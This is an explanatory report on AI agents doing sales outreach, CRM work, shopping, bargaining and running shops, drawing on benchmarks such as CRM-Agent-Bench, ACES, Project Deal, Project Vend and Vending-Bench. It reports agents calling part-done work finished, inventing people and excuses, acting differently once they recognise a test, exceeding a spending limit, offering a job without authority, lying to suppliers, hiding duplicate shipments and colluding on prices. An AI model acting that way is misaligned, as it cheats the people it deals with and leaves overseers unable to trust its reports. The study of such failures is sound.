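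European rules are stricter. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, marketing email to an individual generally needs prior consent, unless the person has already bought something similar from the sender. EU countries have different rules for email to company addresses. A campaign that is legal in Texas may be illegal in Germany, so an agent that finds its own prospects needs to check where each one is.

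Automated calls face tighter limits than email. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial or recorded voice, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices, as 60 Minute Apps' *Yes, AI Agents Make Outbound Calls* notes. Marketing calls that use these voices generally need the recipient's consent in advance, whereas a salesperson can often call a business contact's mobile phone without it.

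Some laws also require the agent to disclose that it is a machine. Tannenbaum cites California's law on bots and the EU's AI Act, whose transparency duties for systems that talk to people have applied since 2 August 2026. A company that must disclose this can't count on the high sales of the undisclosed chatbots from 2019.

Opt-out rules are the ones an agent is most likely to break by accident. Instead of clicking the unsubscribe link, people may reply "not for us, thanks, and please take me off this", or ask on the phone, and the agent has to recognise and record the request. A second agent may then find the same person under another address and contact them again. No public benchmark seems to measure how often these mistakes happen. It is safest for the mail software to block every address on a central opt-out list, so that the agent can add people to the list but can't email them.

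### Keeping customer records

The newest detailed test of record keeping comes from Salesforce, which sells CRM software. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gave 16 systems 555 tasks in nine areas of business, each involving a simulated customer and a fictional company's records. Success rates ranged from 64.32% to 83.60%.

To pass, an agent has to satisfy every check the task lists. Software can do five of the six kinds of check: whether the agent took the required actions, entered the right values, followed the right order, left the records in the right state and avoided anything forbidden. A second language model does the sixth, checking what the agent told the customer.

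In one attempt, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. The agent passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their order, but the attempt failed because the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Grading only the agent's reply would have raised the success rates of four of the systems by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

Few tasks use all six kinds of check. Only 200 of the 555 tasks check the final records, and only 45 check that particular records stayed unchanged. An agent could therefore make the right change, wrongly alter another customer's record and still pass many tasks. Thinkingbox-Bench fails any attempt with an unintended change, which may partly explain why its scores are lower.

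| Model | All tasks | Customer support (125 tasks) | Sales (18) | Marketing (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | 63.2% | 94.4% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.7% | 65.6% | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 61.6% | 100% | 81.0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.7% | 68.0% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 32.0% | 83.3% | 85.7% |

The 16 systems scored lowest in customer support, averaging 56.35%, compared with 77.15% in travel, the next lowest area, and 90.24% in onboarding. Muse Glimmer 30B did best in support despite ranking twelfth overall.

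The sales scores look excellent, but they come from only 18 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all of them, and a single failure would have lowered its score by almost six points.

Banerjee and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.53% and passed 78.20% of the tasks in all three runs, so it was fairly consistent but failed about one task in five at least once. It cost about three cents per task, compared with 34 cents for Claude Opus 5. The researchers did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini 4 model.

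Rules made the tasks harder, though the agents seldom broke them. In the 165 tasks that forbid something, the agents avoided every forbidden action or change in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task in only 66.8%, compared with 82.1% for tasks without such rules. Most failures on the tasks with rules came from not finishing the part that was allowed. For example, an agent might rightly refuse to transfer money from a frozen account but not explain why.

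The test setup may have helped the agents stay within the rules. At each turn, a router chose one type of work, such as transfers or checkout, and gave the agent only the tools for it, so the agent couldn't misuse the others. A firm that connects its whole CRM at once may see more mistakes than agents made in the benchmark.

Leading agents scored much lower on an earlier benchmark, *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), completing about 58% of tasks that took a single request and about 35% of those that needed a conversation. They did best at carrying out set workflows, where the top agents passed 83% of the single-request tasks. The higher score of 84% on CRM-Agent-Bench doesn't show that agents have improved, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and CRMArena-Pro mostly graded whether agents found the right answer.

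The agents in *CRMArena-Pro* were also poor at recognising confidential information. Explicit instructions to protect it helped, but often made the agents worse at the task. This would matter in outreach because an agent that uses the CRM to personalise an email can see what other customers pay. CRM-Agent-Bench checks for the use of another person's data in only 31 tasks, so it provides little evidence that newer models have solved the problem.

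Agents do worse when the records are spread over several applications. The best model, Gemini 4 Neon, completes only 59% of the sales tasks in *AutomationBench*. In the Meridian task described earlier, no single record contains all the facts the agent needs. The agent also has to notice that an urgent support case belongs to the customer's parent company, which changes who should hear about the sale.

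Zapier lists several behaviors that cause the failures. Agents stop when a first search finds nothing, or look in the CRM for something that is in a spreadsheet. They also process only part of a list, then write a summary as if they had finished it. An agent asked to send follow-ups to 40 leads could send 15 emails and report that the job is done. Ordinary software can catch that mistake by comparing the number of emails sent with the number of leads.

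## Do agents choose well when they buy?

Agents are fairly good at finding products that fit a request, but they often get some part of the order wrong. In the published tests on live websites, they failed most of the time. When several products fit equally well, an agent's choice can depend on where a product sits on the page or on one sentence from its seller.

An agent can fail at a purchase in different ways, and a single success rate doesn't distinguish between them. If it orders toner for the wrong printer, it hasn't met the request. If it orders the right toner but overlooks the same cartridge at a lower price, it has chosen badly. If it sends the toner to the company's old address, it has made a mistake at checkout.

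### Filling the cart

*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 291 requests for products that have to work together, such as the parts of a computer or a meal for a group. The researchers work for JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Each request came with five or six coupons and a budget that had to cover delivery fees. Any basket that met the request could pass, and every request had at least one such basket.

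GPT-5.5 did best, but only when it reasoned at length before answering:

| What had to be right | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.5 without |
|---|---|---|
| Items meet every requirement | 83.8% | 64.9% |
| Final price within budget | 86.3% | 61.9% |
| Best permitted coupons | 94.2% | 39.2% |
| Prices and discounts reported correctly | 90.4% | 70.8% |
| Clear explanation | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| All of these | 61.2% | 14.4% |

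The 61.2% understates how often the order was right, because a poor explanation also counts as a failure. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 passed the item checks in 83.8% of tasks and the combined coupon and budget checks in the same percentage, so it passed both in at least 67.6%.

Long requests are hard mainly because small error rates add up. An agent that meets each requirement 98% of the time will meet all ten in only

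$$0.98^{10} \approx 82\%$$

of cases, and these requests had more than ten requirements on average. The models most often missed requirements that link one item to another, such as a case that has to fit a particular phone. Quantities came next. Somebody who checks an agent's order should probably look at those two things first.

Smaller models make cruder mistakes. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on helping a simulated customer shop from a catalogue of 10,000 products. The final cart held exactly the right items in the right quantities in 30% to 57% of trials. Qwen3.5-35B found 85% of what customers wanted, the most of any model, but about 11% of what it left in their carts was unwanted. Qwen3-30B often said it had taken actions that it hadn't, and 63% of its conversations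 hit the turn limit. Two models gave unsupported product descriptions about four times as often as the others.

The simulated customers were unusually helpful. After a failed search they sometimes supplied the exact product name, which a real customer often wouldn't know.

An agent can also miss the best offer because it doesn't look widely enough. In an example from *EverydayBench* (2026), a user asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to compare offers for a sneaker across its maker and the big shoe sellers. The model listed five offers, all from one shop.

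### Getting through the checkout

In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. Software blocked the last request of each task, so no real order went through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. On 68 of the tasks, no model succeeded.

Many sites blocked the agents or required verification, and some agents responded by retrying repeatedly. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls in failed attempts, compared with 64 in successful ones. Six of the eight models also often reached the final confirmation page but didn't submit. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but it matters little to a user who only has to press "Place order".

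Submitting the wrong order is much worse than failing to submit one. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard for a newer set of 130 tasks separates the two, though in May 2026 it listed only one model, Owl Alpha. The agent sent the right kind of final request in 48.5% of tasks, but both the request and its contents were right in only 18.5%. About 62% of those requests therefore failed the check of their contents. A grocery order with the wrong delivery address would fail this check, even though the shop's confirmation page would look normal.

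*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of more recent models in a simulated world, using 104 errands that included shopping, bookings and correspondence. With only basic instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 64% of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol 51% and GLM 5.3 Flash 50%. The researchers work for Wajo, whose own assistant completed 71%.

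The difference at checkout was partly in how careful the agents were. When shipping pushed an order over the user's limit, Wajo's assistant stopped, while a model with basic instructions paid and reported the excess afterwards. Wajo's assistant also went through the cart page, where some discount codes appear, but missed codes shown only on the product page. A spending limit is safer in the payment software than in the prompt, because the software can refuse the payment.

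Sometimes an agent can't know the total price when it chooses. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes a resort whose page gave a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax. An agent with a fixed budget could read the whole page and still not know whether it could afford the stay. In the paper's automated survey of 330 online shops, only 18 published terms that were enough to determine the full price.

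The survey covered what shops publish, so an agent that continues to checkout may still learn the total. But of 555 merchants' sites, 18.9% had home pages that neither kind of automated visitor could read when it identified itself as automated. Among retail sites, the share was 29%. Payment protocols can record what the user authorised, but they don't show that the cart matches what the user asked for. It therefore helps to give the agent a limit on the full price, including tax and delivery, and tell it to stop if it can't confirm that price.

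### Which of eight products?

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES to study how an agent chooses between products that would all do, such as eight staplers. The shop shows eight products in two rows of four, and the agent has to buy one that would suit a typical person. The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight types of product, shuffling the positions and randomly changing prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. Because the changes were random, they could measure how much each feature affected the choice.

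They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score $U$ that adds up the effects of all these features. The probability that the agent buys product $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

If the eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time. The published estimates imply these shares instead:

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
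|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, 1st | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, 2nd | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, 3rd | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, 4th | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, 1st | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, 2nd | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, 3rd | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, 4th | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favour products in the top row, but they favour different positions within it. GPT-4.1 would buy a product in the top left corner about three times as often as Claude Sonnet 4 would. An update can also change which row a model favours. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in its official release.

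Badges also affect which products agents choose. If Gemini 2.5 Flash would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raises that to 42.6%, while a "Sponsored" tag lowers it to 7.9%. The models preferred lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, as a sensible shopper would.

But the agents sometimes missed small advantages. Among otherwise identical products, GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper one about 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose one rated 0.1 higher 28.7% of the time. The latest models in the study made almost no errors when the user named a budget, colour or brand, so users who care about price are better off saying so than asking for "a good stapler".

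### Why "ignore position" doesn't work

Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, but its effect on their choices barely shrank. When they replaced the web page with a plain text list, the agents still favoured certain places in it. When told to prioritise price, the agents gave much more weight to price and less to the "Overall Pick" badge, but some position bias remained.

A likely reason is that a model compares prices explicitly, while position affects how it reads the options. If GPT-4.1 isn't applying a rule that the first product is best, telling it to drop the rule won't help.

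Software can do more than a prompt here by running the choice several times, with the products in a different order each time, and keeping the product that wins most often. Each product then gets its share of good and bad positions. If the winner changes with every shuffle, the agent has no real preference, and the software might as well take the cheapest product. The cost of the extra model calls is trivial for a laptop order but perhaps not for a box of staples.

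### Ratings, prices and nudges

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses ABxLab to test how agents choose between two products, each on its own page. Software adds a short text to one of the pages, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, first with real product pairs, then with pairs that had equal ratings, and then with pairs that had equal ratings and prices.

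The table gives the average increase, in percentage points, in the chance that the agent chose the product with the added text:

| Chooser | Real pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | – | – |

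For GPT-5 and o3, the added text works largely as a tie-breaker, with a modest effect when the products differ and a very large one when they are otherwise equal. Choosing the best seller from two otherwise equal products does the user no harm, so the last column may overstate how easily the agents are misled.

Some models are far more easily swayed than people, though Cherep and colleagues conclude this about agents in general. On the real pairs, the only ones people also judged, the added text swayed nine of the 17 models less than it swayed the people. That comparison is rough because there were only 30 human participants. The gap is much wider for ratings. A higher rating made GPT-5 about 62 points more likely to choose a product, compared with 5 points for people. Following ratings isn't obviously a mistake, though the researchers note that ratings often correlate poorly with objective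 quality.

Unlike position bias, the effect of a recommendation is easy to change through the prompt. It almost disappeared when agents were told that the user doesn't trust experts' recommendations, but agents told that the user values them highly followed them nearly every time and mostly disregarded price and ratings. A casual remark in a user's profile could therefore change purchases far more than the user intended.

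### What a sales claim is worth

A claim does real harm when the agent pays extra for it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much extra, in an audit of 113,472 trials published in October 2026. The agent sees two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and one has a sales claim in its description. The researchers raise the price of that product in steps, up to 26% above the other, until the agent chooses it only half the time. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the agent still chooses it at a premium of $g$, the claim's price-equivalent is

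$$\text{PE} = \text{the smallest } g \text{ for which } S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

GPT-4o was asked to recommend one of two pairs of headphones, both priced at $100, where one listing added "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." It recommended that pair in all 144 trials. It kept favouring the pair as the price rose, until its choices split evenly at about $112.90. The seller could therefore charge almost $13 more for the same headphones and still be recommended half the time.

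When the claim was instead "Only a few left in stock," GPT-4o still chose those headphones 95% of the time at equal prices, but the advantage was gone when they cost $101.60. The two claims would look almost equally powerful in a test that only counted choices at equal prices. Six of the sentences and framings the researchers tried on GPT-4o won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price.

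| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | $1.30 | $0.40 | $0 | $0 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | $12.90 | $1.80 | $13.40 | $2.00 |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | $21.40 | $8.00 | $15.10 | $15.40 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | $19.80 | $1.60 | $14.00 | $1.50 |
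| "Only a few left in stock." | $1.60 | $0 | $0 | $0.30 |

The amounts are premiums on $100 headphones. Jev is a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text.

A model may choose a much more expensive product because a claim such as "best-selling" strongly influences its choice, or because price has little effect on it. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the "best-selling" product at more than double the price. But it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the prices differed by 10%, so the large premium is weak evidence that the label influenced it strongly.

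ACES implies much larger premiums than the audit. It estimates that a seller with an "Overall Pick" badge could charge 92% more without Claude Sonnet 4 buying the product less often. Price has less influence in ACES because the products differ in many ways and the prompt doesn't mention price, whereas in the audit price is the only other difference between products. Neither study's estimates predict how much an agent would overpay in a particular shop. The audit's premiums changed by up to about eight percentage points when the researchers reworded the task.

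### Information or wording?

It can be reasonable to pay more for a best seller. If 10,000 people have bought a pair of headphones, that is some evidence that they work, even when a less popular pair has the same rating. Buecheler and colleagues accept this, and describe the price-equivalent as a measure of the seller's influence, not as proof of an irrational bias.

Several of their tests help separate the two explanations. To check whether any extra sentence would have the same effect, they gave the rival product a neutral sentence of the same length, and the best-seller claim was still worth 10.6%. When both products had neutral sentences, neither gained more than about 1%. When they put "Recommended by audio experts" on coffee machines, GPT-4o would pay only 1.9% extra, compared with 21.6% when the experts were in the right field. So GPT-4o was responding to what the claims meant, mostly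 sensibly.

Other tests keep the information the same and change only the wording. In one, GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for a product when the listing stated that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it than when it stated that 1 out of 10 returns it. Llama 3.3 70B and Jev would pay nothing extra, and GPT-4o showed no preference between a percentage and the equivalent fraction, so this weakness is specific to certain models and phrasings.

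The argument from information also holds only if the claim is true, which the audit assumes. On a real listing, the seller writes the claim, and the agent may have no way to check it. Any seller can add such a claim for free, so it is weak evidence, and $12.90 looks like too much to pay for it. Sales figures from the marketplace itself would deserve more trust.

Many of the models in these studies are now old. ACES and ABxLab used models from 2025 or earlier, and the audit ran its full set of tests only on GPT-4o and Jev. Position bias may already have been fading in stronger models. In ABxLab, GPT-5 and o3 showed no significant preference for either position once ratings were equal, though the added text still swayed both models. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) uses similar matched comparisons, but it tests whether agents favour items from particular sources. Nobody appears to have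 repeated the three experiments on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. A firm that plans to let one of them choose suppliers should therefore run a small test itself, which can be done in an afternoon by swapping the order of two offers and raising one price in steps.

### When sellers and marketplaces adapt

Sellers can use AI to write product descriptions that buying agents are more likely to choose. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points.

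Marketplaces may have more power than sellers because they control the order of the products. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a marketplace and six sellers that learned by trial and error what earned them the most. The shopping agent was a formula with biases based on ACES and other studies. Buyers' value (quality minus price) fell by 37.1% when both the marketplace and the sellers learned, and by 27.0% when only the marketplace did. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned.

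That last surprising result arose because better sellers in the simulation had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions, so the best products tended to have the most polished listings. It may not hold in real markets, where sellers of poor products can also afford a language model. Position had a larger effect. When position bias was the agent's only bias, buyers still lost 29.4%, because sellers could pay for the places the agent favoured. Affonso also cites Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which agents strongly favoured the first offer they received.

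Shuffling the results before the agent sees them would remove much of this advantage, but only among the products the marketplace chose to show. For a large order, the agent should also search elsewhere.

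## Can agents bargain, or run a shop, on someone's behalf?

The shopping agents in those tests had to accept the seller's price or go elsewhere. An agent that haggles also has to judge what the other side would accept, without revealing its own user's limit. In one trial with real goods, agents bargained well enough to satisfy most of their users, although a weaker agent got worse prices and its user hardly noticed. Running a whole business is much harder. In late 2026, three of the newest models started 15 small businesses with real money, and all 15 lost money.

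### A week of haggling

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings with one another. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and made offers in a Slack channel. Nobody could approve or stop a deal once trading had begun, which Anthropic doesn't recommend outside an experiment.

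The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They bargained in ordinary sentences with no set procedure. One employee's agent, which he had told to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, tried to buy a bike. A colleague's agent offered a worn folding one for about $75. The first agent countered with $55, and they agreed on $65.

Afterwards the employees met and exchanged the goods. In a survey, 46% said they would pay for a service like this. But they had volunteered, they worked for the company that makes the agent, and they were trading with colleagues, mostly for small sums. Agents that deal with strangers will meet people who want to cheat them.

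The agents made some mistakes even in this friendly market. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which he would have noticed if it had asked him. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply and blamed a house move it had made up. That did no harm here, but an agent that invents facts while negotiating a contract could get its user into a legal dispute.

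### What a stronger agent was worth

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees didn't know about the difference until they had completed the survey.

| Outcome | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 |
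|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

The average price was $20.05, so the stronger model was worth about 13% to a seller and 12% to a buyer. The gap on individual items could be much larger. Haiku sold the folding bike to the same buyer for $38. It also sold a lab-grown ruby for $35 after asking for $40, while Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up to $65.

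Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference that the buyer's model makes when the item is the same. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the agents traded, so the figures in the table are a better guide.

People rated the deals almost equally fair whichever model had represented them, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance.

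People may still be able to tell when an agent bargains badly for them. The only run that counted used Opus for everyone, so nobody actually paid more or received less because of Haiku. A couple of dollars on second-hand goods is also easy to overlook. A company that loses 12% on a year's supply of packaging has more reason to check, and it can ask for other quotes.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic adjusted for those prices. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that instructions did affect agents' performance in other research, so this result may not hold for larger or less friendly negotiations.

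### Reaching a deal and getting a good one

Suppose the owner of a bike would take $30 for it, and the buyer would pay up to $80. Any price between these limits leaves both better off, and together they gain $50. If $s$ is the seller's limit, $b$ the buyer's limit and $p$ the price, then

$$\text{seller's share of the gain} = \frac{p - s}{b - s}$$

At $38 the seller gets 16% of the gain, and at $65 she gets 70%. A test that only counts agreements would score both as successes. SocialReasoning-Bench, mentioned earlier for its negotiations over meeting times, tests whether an agent secures value for its user as well as reaching a deal.

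The formula also shows why an agent should keep its user's limit secret from the seller. A seller who learns that the buyer would pay up to $80 has little reason to accept $50. But the agent itself needs to know the limit, or it may reject a price that its user would have paid.

An agent can also do badly by accepting too early. In Magentic Marketplace, the simulated market mentioned earlier, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, customers' agents contact businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. All the models tested favored the first offer, which gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage from a fast response as from better quality, so sellers in such a market would gain more by speeding up replies than by improving products. A buyer can avoid much of this by having software hold offers until several have arrived, then shuffle them as it would product listings.

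Companies used software to negotiate with suppliers before today's language models. The best-known figures come from Walmart, which tested a chatbot from the startup Pactum on suppliers whose contracts its buyers had little time to negotiate. A 2022 article in *Harvard Business Review*, written partly by Walmart managers, reported that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers it approached and saved an average of 1.5%. Walmart's target was 20% agreement, but that isn't a measure of how often human buyers succeed. The result suggests that automation saves money when the alternative is not to negotiate at all. It is weak evidence of whether a current agent would beat a good buyer on a major contract, and the people reporting it had a stake in the project.

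### A shop in the office

Running a shop requires bargaining, remembering what things cost, keeping the shelves full and refusing unreasonable requests for months on end. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in its San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Staff of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

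Claudius found suppliers of unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It priced metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

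Customers soon talked Claudius into giving discounts. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

An unexplained episode began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It later said this was an April Fool's joke, citing a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened, and went back to work.

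### Checklists and a manager

The second phase went much better. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by December 2025, and the business had expanded to New York and London. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 in this phase, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had a CRM, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered anything.

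Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time of a newly requested product before giving a quote. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. It's hard to say how much any single change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, and customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

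A second agent in the role of chief executive helped much less. Anthropic named it Seymour Cash. It set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Seymour approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount cost only part of it.

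The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Seymour's arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message it calculated that the shop, with sales of $2,649.20, was $12,287.25 short of its $15,000 target, when the correct figure was $12,350.80.

Anthropic points out that the manager and Claudius used the same model, so they had much the same blind spots and would usually find the same requests reasonable. A third agent, which only designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more useful, perhaps because it had a separate job. A firm that wants to stop its agent from selling at a loss should therefore probably set a minimum price in the checkout software, where customers can't negotiate it down, before adding a supervising agent.

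Neither agent recognised legal limits. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour enthusiastically drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose. At $1.00 a pound, the shop would have owed $140. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

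In another case, when an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius asked him to become its security officer and began negotiating a wage of $10 an hour, which is below California's legal minimum. It had no authority to hire anyone. Both times a colleague stepped in before any harm was done, but a small firm can't count on having someone nearby who knows the relevant law.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the shop in their newsroom, and the reporters got free stock from it. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, an AI-generated summary of press reports, puts the losses at more than $1,000. The reporters were trying to make the shop fail, so this figure isn't a guide to how much it would lose with ordinary customers. But a shop on the open internet would attract some people who try just as hard and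 are less likely to disclose their methods.

Even in the second phase, a person had to make the purchases. Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no way to pay, so that it would have to check with a human before buying anything. People also stocked the shelves and helped the agents when they got into trouble. The improved results therefore came from an agent with human help. Other machines from the period had human help too. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven in the offices of AI and related companies, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that Andon Labs staff might help the agents with ordering and restocking for a fee.

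### A simulated year of vending

Conditions in a real shop change from month to month, which makes it hard to compare models. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) solves this with a simulated vending machine. In the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages.

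The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its location and has a year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, moves stock into the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge it, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and each score is the average of several runs.

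These are some of the scores published by mid-November 2026, with the cost of running the model where Andon Labs gives it:

| Model | Balance after a year | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

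The best models now work steadily through the whole year, and Andon Labs finds that they get good prices from suppliers by haggling or looking for better offers. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly four times the best score. The estimate is a calculation of what good decisions would bring in, not what a person earned by running the machine.

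Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, surprisingly low for a model that leads on many other tests. It recognized the simulation as a test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, quotes it recalling details from the Vending-Bench paper about how the simulation sets demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result.

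A model that treats the test as a test may act differently with real customers, so its score is an unreliable guide to how it would run a real shop. Fable 5.2 acted less cautiously a few weeks later, when Andon Labs gave it real money.

### Lying to suppliers

A high balance also doesn't show whether the agent earned it honestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models in the title lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so the company counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed it had made up the number on purpose.

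In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. Claude then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

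Some agents also colluded with competitors. In a version of the test where several agents run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing scheme in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and always rejected it.

It isn't clear that misconduct earns agents more money. Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra lying, and it earned more than any of the three models they did catch. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and made less money. The instructions may also contribute to misconduct, since Vending-Bench tells agents that only their bank balance counts.

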